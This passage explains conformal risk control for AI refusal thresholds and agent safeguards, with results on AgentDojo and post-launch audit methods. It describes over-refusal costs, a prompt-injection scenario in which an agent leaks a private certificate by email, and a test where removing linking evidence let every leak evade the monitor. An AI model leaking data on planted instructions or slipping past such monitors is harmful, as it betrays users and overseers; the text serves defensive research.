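The rule picks 0.6. It adds 1 to the numerator as if the next request were certain to get a harmful answer, and the proof depends on this. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which pools the new request with the n labelled ones, leaves out each of the n + 1 in turn, and applies the rule to the rest. Because the rule assumes that the omitted request gets a harmful answer, the total loss over all n + 1 requests at the chosen threshold can't exceed (n + 1)α.

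None of the n + 1 chosen thresholds can be above the highest threshold at which that total stays within (n + 1)α. Lowering a threshold never increases a loss, so the losses of the left-out requests, each at its own threshold, also add up to at most (n + 1)α and average at most α. If the new request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss is at most α.

### What the guarantee leaves out

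With losses between 0 and 1, the left side of the rule is at least 1/(n + 1) even if the system lets no harmful answers through, so the method can't certify any α below that. Certifying one in a million takes at least 999,999 labelled requests, and with exactly that many, the threshold must block every harmful answer among them. Refusing every request also prevents harmful answers, and doesn't require any labelled data.

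By the 3/n rule, 999,999 harmless answers with no harmful ones give 95% confidence that the risk is below about three in a million. Conformal risk control can guarantee a risk of at most one in a million from the same number of examples because its guarantee is weaker. It bounds the average risk over all the sets of labelled requests that the developer might have drawn, so the risk at the threshold chosen from one set can be higher than α. Extreme value forecasts can estimate smaller probabilities with less data, but only by assuming that a trend continues.

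At this scale, the judge's mistakes can make the method unusable. Even with only 100 false flags among the million labels, the threshold would have to be low enough to refuse all 100 of the wrongly flagged requests. If the false flags were spread evenly across the scores, the system could answer only about the safest 1% of all requests. People could remove the false flags by hand, but harmful answers that the judge missed would still make the guarantee false.

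The method also assumes that the labelled requests and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true if the developer draws them all at random from the same stable traffic. As with extreme value forecasts, the assumption fails when traffic changes after release. In the worst case, an attacker finds a harmful request that gets through and sends it thousands of times, though it may not appear among the labelled requests.

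Even when the assumption holds, a low average rate of harmful answers can hide a high rate in one subject. If 2% of requests are about biology, half of those could get harmful answers while the overall rate stayed at 1%. A separate threshold for biology would fix this, but setting it would require labelled biology requests. If fewer than 1% of answers would be harmful without any safeguard, a 1% limit may let the system answer everything.

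### An application to agents

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues apply the method to AI agents. Their example is an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Each action may look harmless on its own, so they define the loss over a whole episode, from the start of a task until the agent finishes or the system stops it. The loss is 1 if any harmful event from a list fixed in advance happens during the episode.

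A simple program gives each action a risk score before the agent takes it. If the score is above the threshold, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person or an isolated test environment. The basic version, CARB, sets the threshold by conformal risk control on recorded episodes. G-CARB also follows links such as shared file names and copied text, so that the scoring program sees only the earlier steps connected to the proposed action.

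The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text that an agent reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker. They recorded 984 episodes for each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They then randomly split each model's episodes in half 200 times, using 492 to set the threshold and 492 to test it. With no safeguard, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 22.5% of Qwen3's included a harmful event.

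The next table shows the downsides of different limits. Its figures come from a control version in which the scoring program received the same number of earlier steps as in G-CARB, but chosen at random. G-CARB's results were very similar.

| Model | Limit α | Episodes with harm | Episodes stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| | 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
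| | 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| | 20% | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| | 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| | 20% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

Average harm stayed below the limit in every row, but the agents did almost no work under the strict limits. Under the 5% limit, the system stopped nearly all of Qwen3's episodes, and 4.1% still included harm from before the stop. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the scores are, but poorer scores lead to more stops. The 20% limit was above Qwen2.5's ordinary rate of harm, so the system stopped none of its episodes.

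Choosing fewer steps helped. At the 5% limit, G-CARB stopped 16 percentage points fewer of Qwen2.5's episodes than a version that used the full history, and Qwen2.5 completed 10 points more of its tasks. But choosing steps at random helped about as much, because the scoring program raises its score for any private record in its input, even an unrelated one. Following the links made a difference in a set of constructed cases with 80 leaks and 240 similar episodes without a leak. All the versions stopped every leak, but G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, while the full-history version stopped a third and the random version two thirds.

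The experiment also shows that results depend heavily on how loss is defined. The researchers tried limiting the rate of harm per action, which counts one harmful action in a 20-step episode as 5%. With a limit of 5%, the measured rate for Qwen2.5 was 2.7%, below the limit, but 13.3% of episodes included harm, the same as with no safeguard. Similarly, a developer who limits the share of harmful answers can underestimate the share of harmful conversations.

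Splitting one fixed collection at random makes the episodes exchangeable by design, so the benchmark results provide little evidence of how the method would handle new attacks. In a more informative test on the constructed leaks, the researchers set a threshold, then removed the evidence that linked each private record to the email, and every leak got through. They acknowledge that nobody has independently checked their record of harmful events, and that it can miss private information that an agent has paraphrased.

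### Checking a threshold after launch

Because traffic changes, a developer has to keep checking whether the threshold still works. A judge can label the answers the model gave, but not the ones it would have given to requests the system refused. Banks similarly never learn which of the loan applicants they turn down would have repaid.

Because refused requests produce no answers, monitoring can give a developer reasons to lower a refusal threshold but no evidence that raising it is safe. Suppose a system refuses every request with a score above 0.3. The developer can count how many harmful answers a threshold of 0.2 would have prevented, because the system answered those requests, but can't tell how many a threshold of 0.4 would have let through.

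Offline sampling can supply much of this evidence. The developer draws refused requests at random, has the model answer them where no user can see the results, and has a judge label the answers as harmful or harmless. If 30 of 1,000 requests get a harmful answer, about 2% to 4% of all refused requests would have gotten one, and the rest were false refusals by the judge's standard. The developer can combine these labels with labels from a random sample of answered requests, matching the proportions of refused and answered requests in real traffic, and run conformal risk control again, which could raise or lower the threshold.

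This works best when a guard refused the request, because if the model itself refused, new samples will mostly be refusals too. It is harder for agents, because someone has to simulate how websites and other people would have responded to each action. Offline answers also can't show what the user would have done with them.

A random audit comes closer to that. The system answers a small, known share of the requests it would normally refuse, and the developer weights each result by the inverse of that share. For example, the system might answer 1% of the requests that score between 0.3 and 0.4, and the developer would count each one 100 times. If 12 of 400 audited answers are harmful, the estimated risk in that range is 3%. The developer can also look for later signs of harm, such as complaints or further messages from the same person.

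But this audit releases 12 harmful answers. That may be acceptable for rude jokes but not for help with biological weapons, where a developer would have to rely on offline sampling and human reviewers. Rerouting is a compromise because the conversation continues, and the user's next messages may reveal why they made the request.

Audits also have to include requests that the system classifies as safe, or they will miss the harmful ones it fails to detect. In one of two tests on real traffic, Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1's classifiers block defensive security work. It sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the new classifiers would block. They blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5. The older models had lighter safeguards,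 which avoids much of the problem of missing answers, although people may ask a new model for different things.

For the other test, which covered searches for software flaws, Anthropic drew its sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. If those probes miss one harmful request in five, that fifth can't appear in the sample. A classifier that misses the same requests could then catch every harmful request in the test but only 80% in use. To avoid this, every request must have some chance of being sampled. Evaluators can still sample high-scoring requests more often and reweight the results, as in importance sampling.

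All of these checks require the developer to keep users' requests. Anthropic stores all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false alarms. This policy helps the company's own audits but has made outside checks harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the policy. Several could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their questions or sent them to Opus 4.8.
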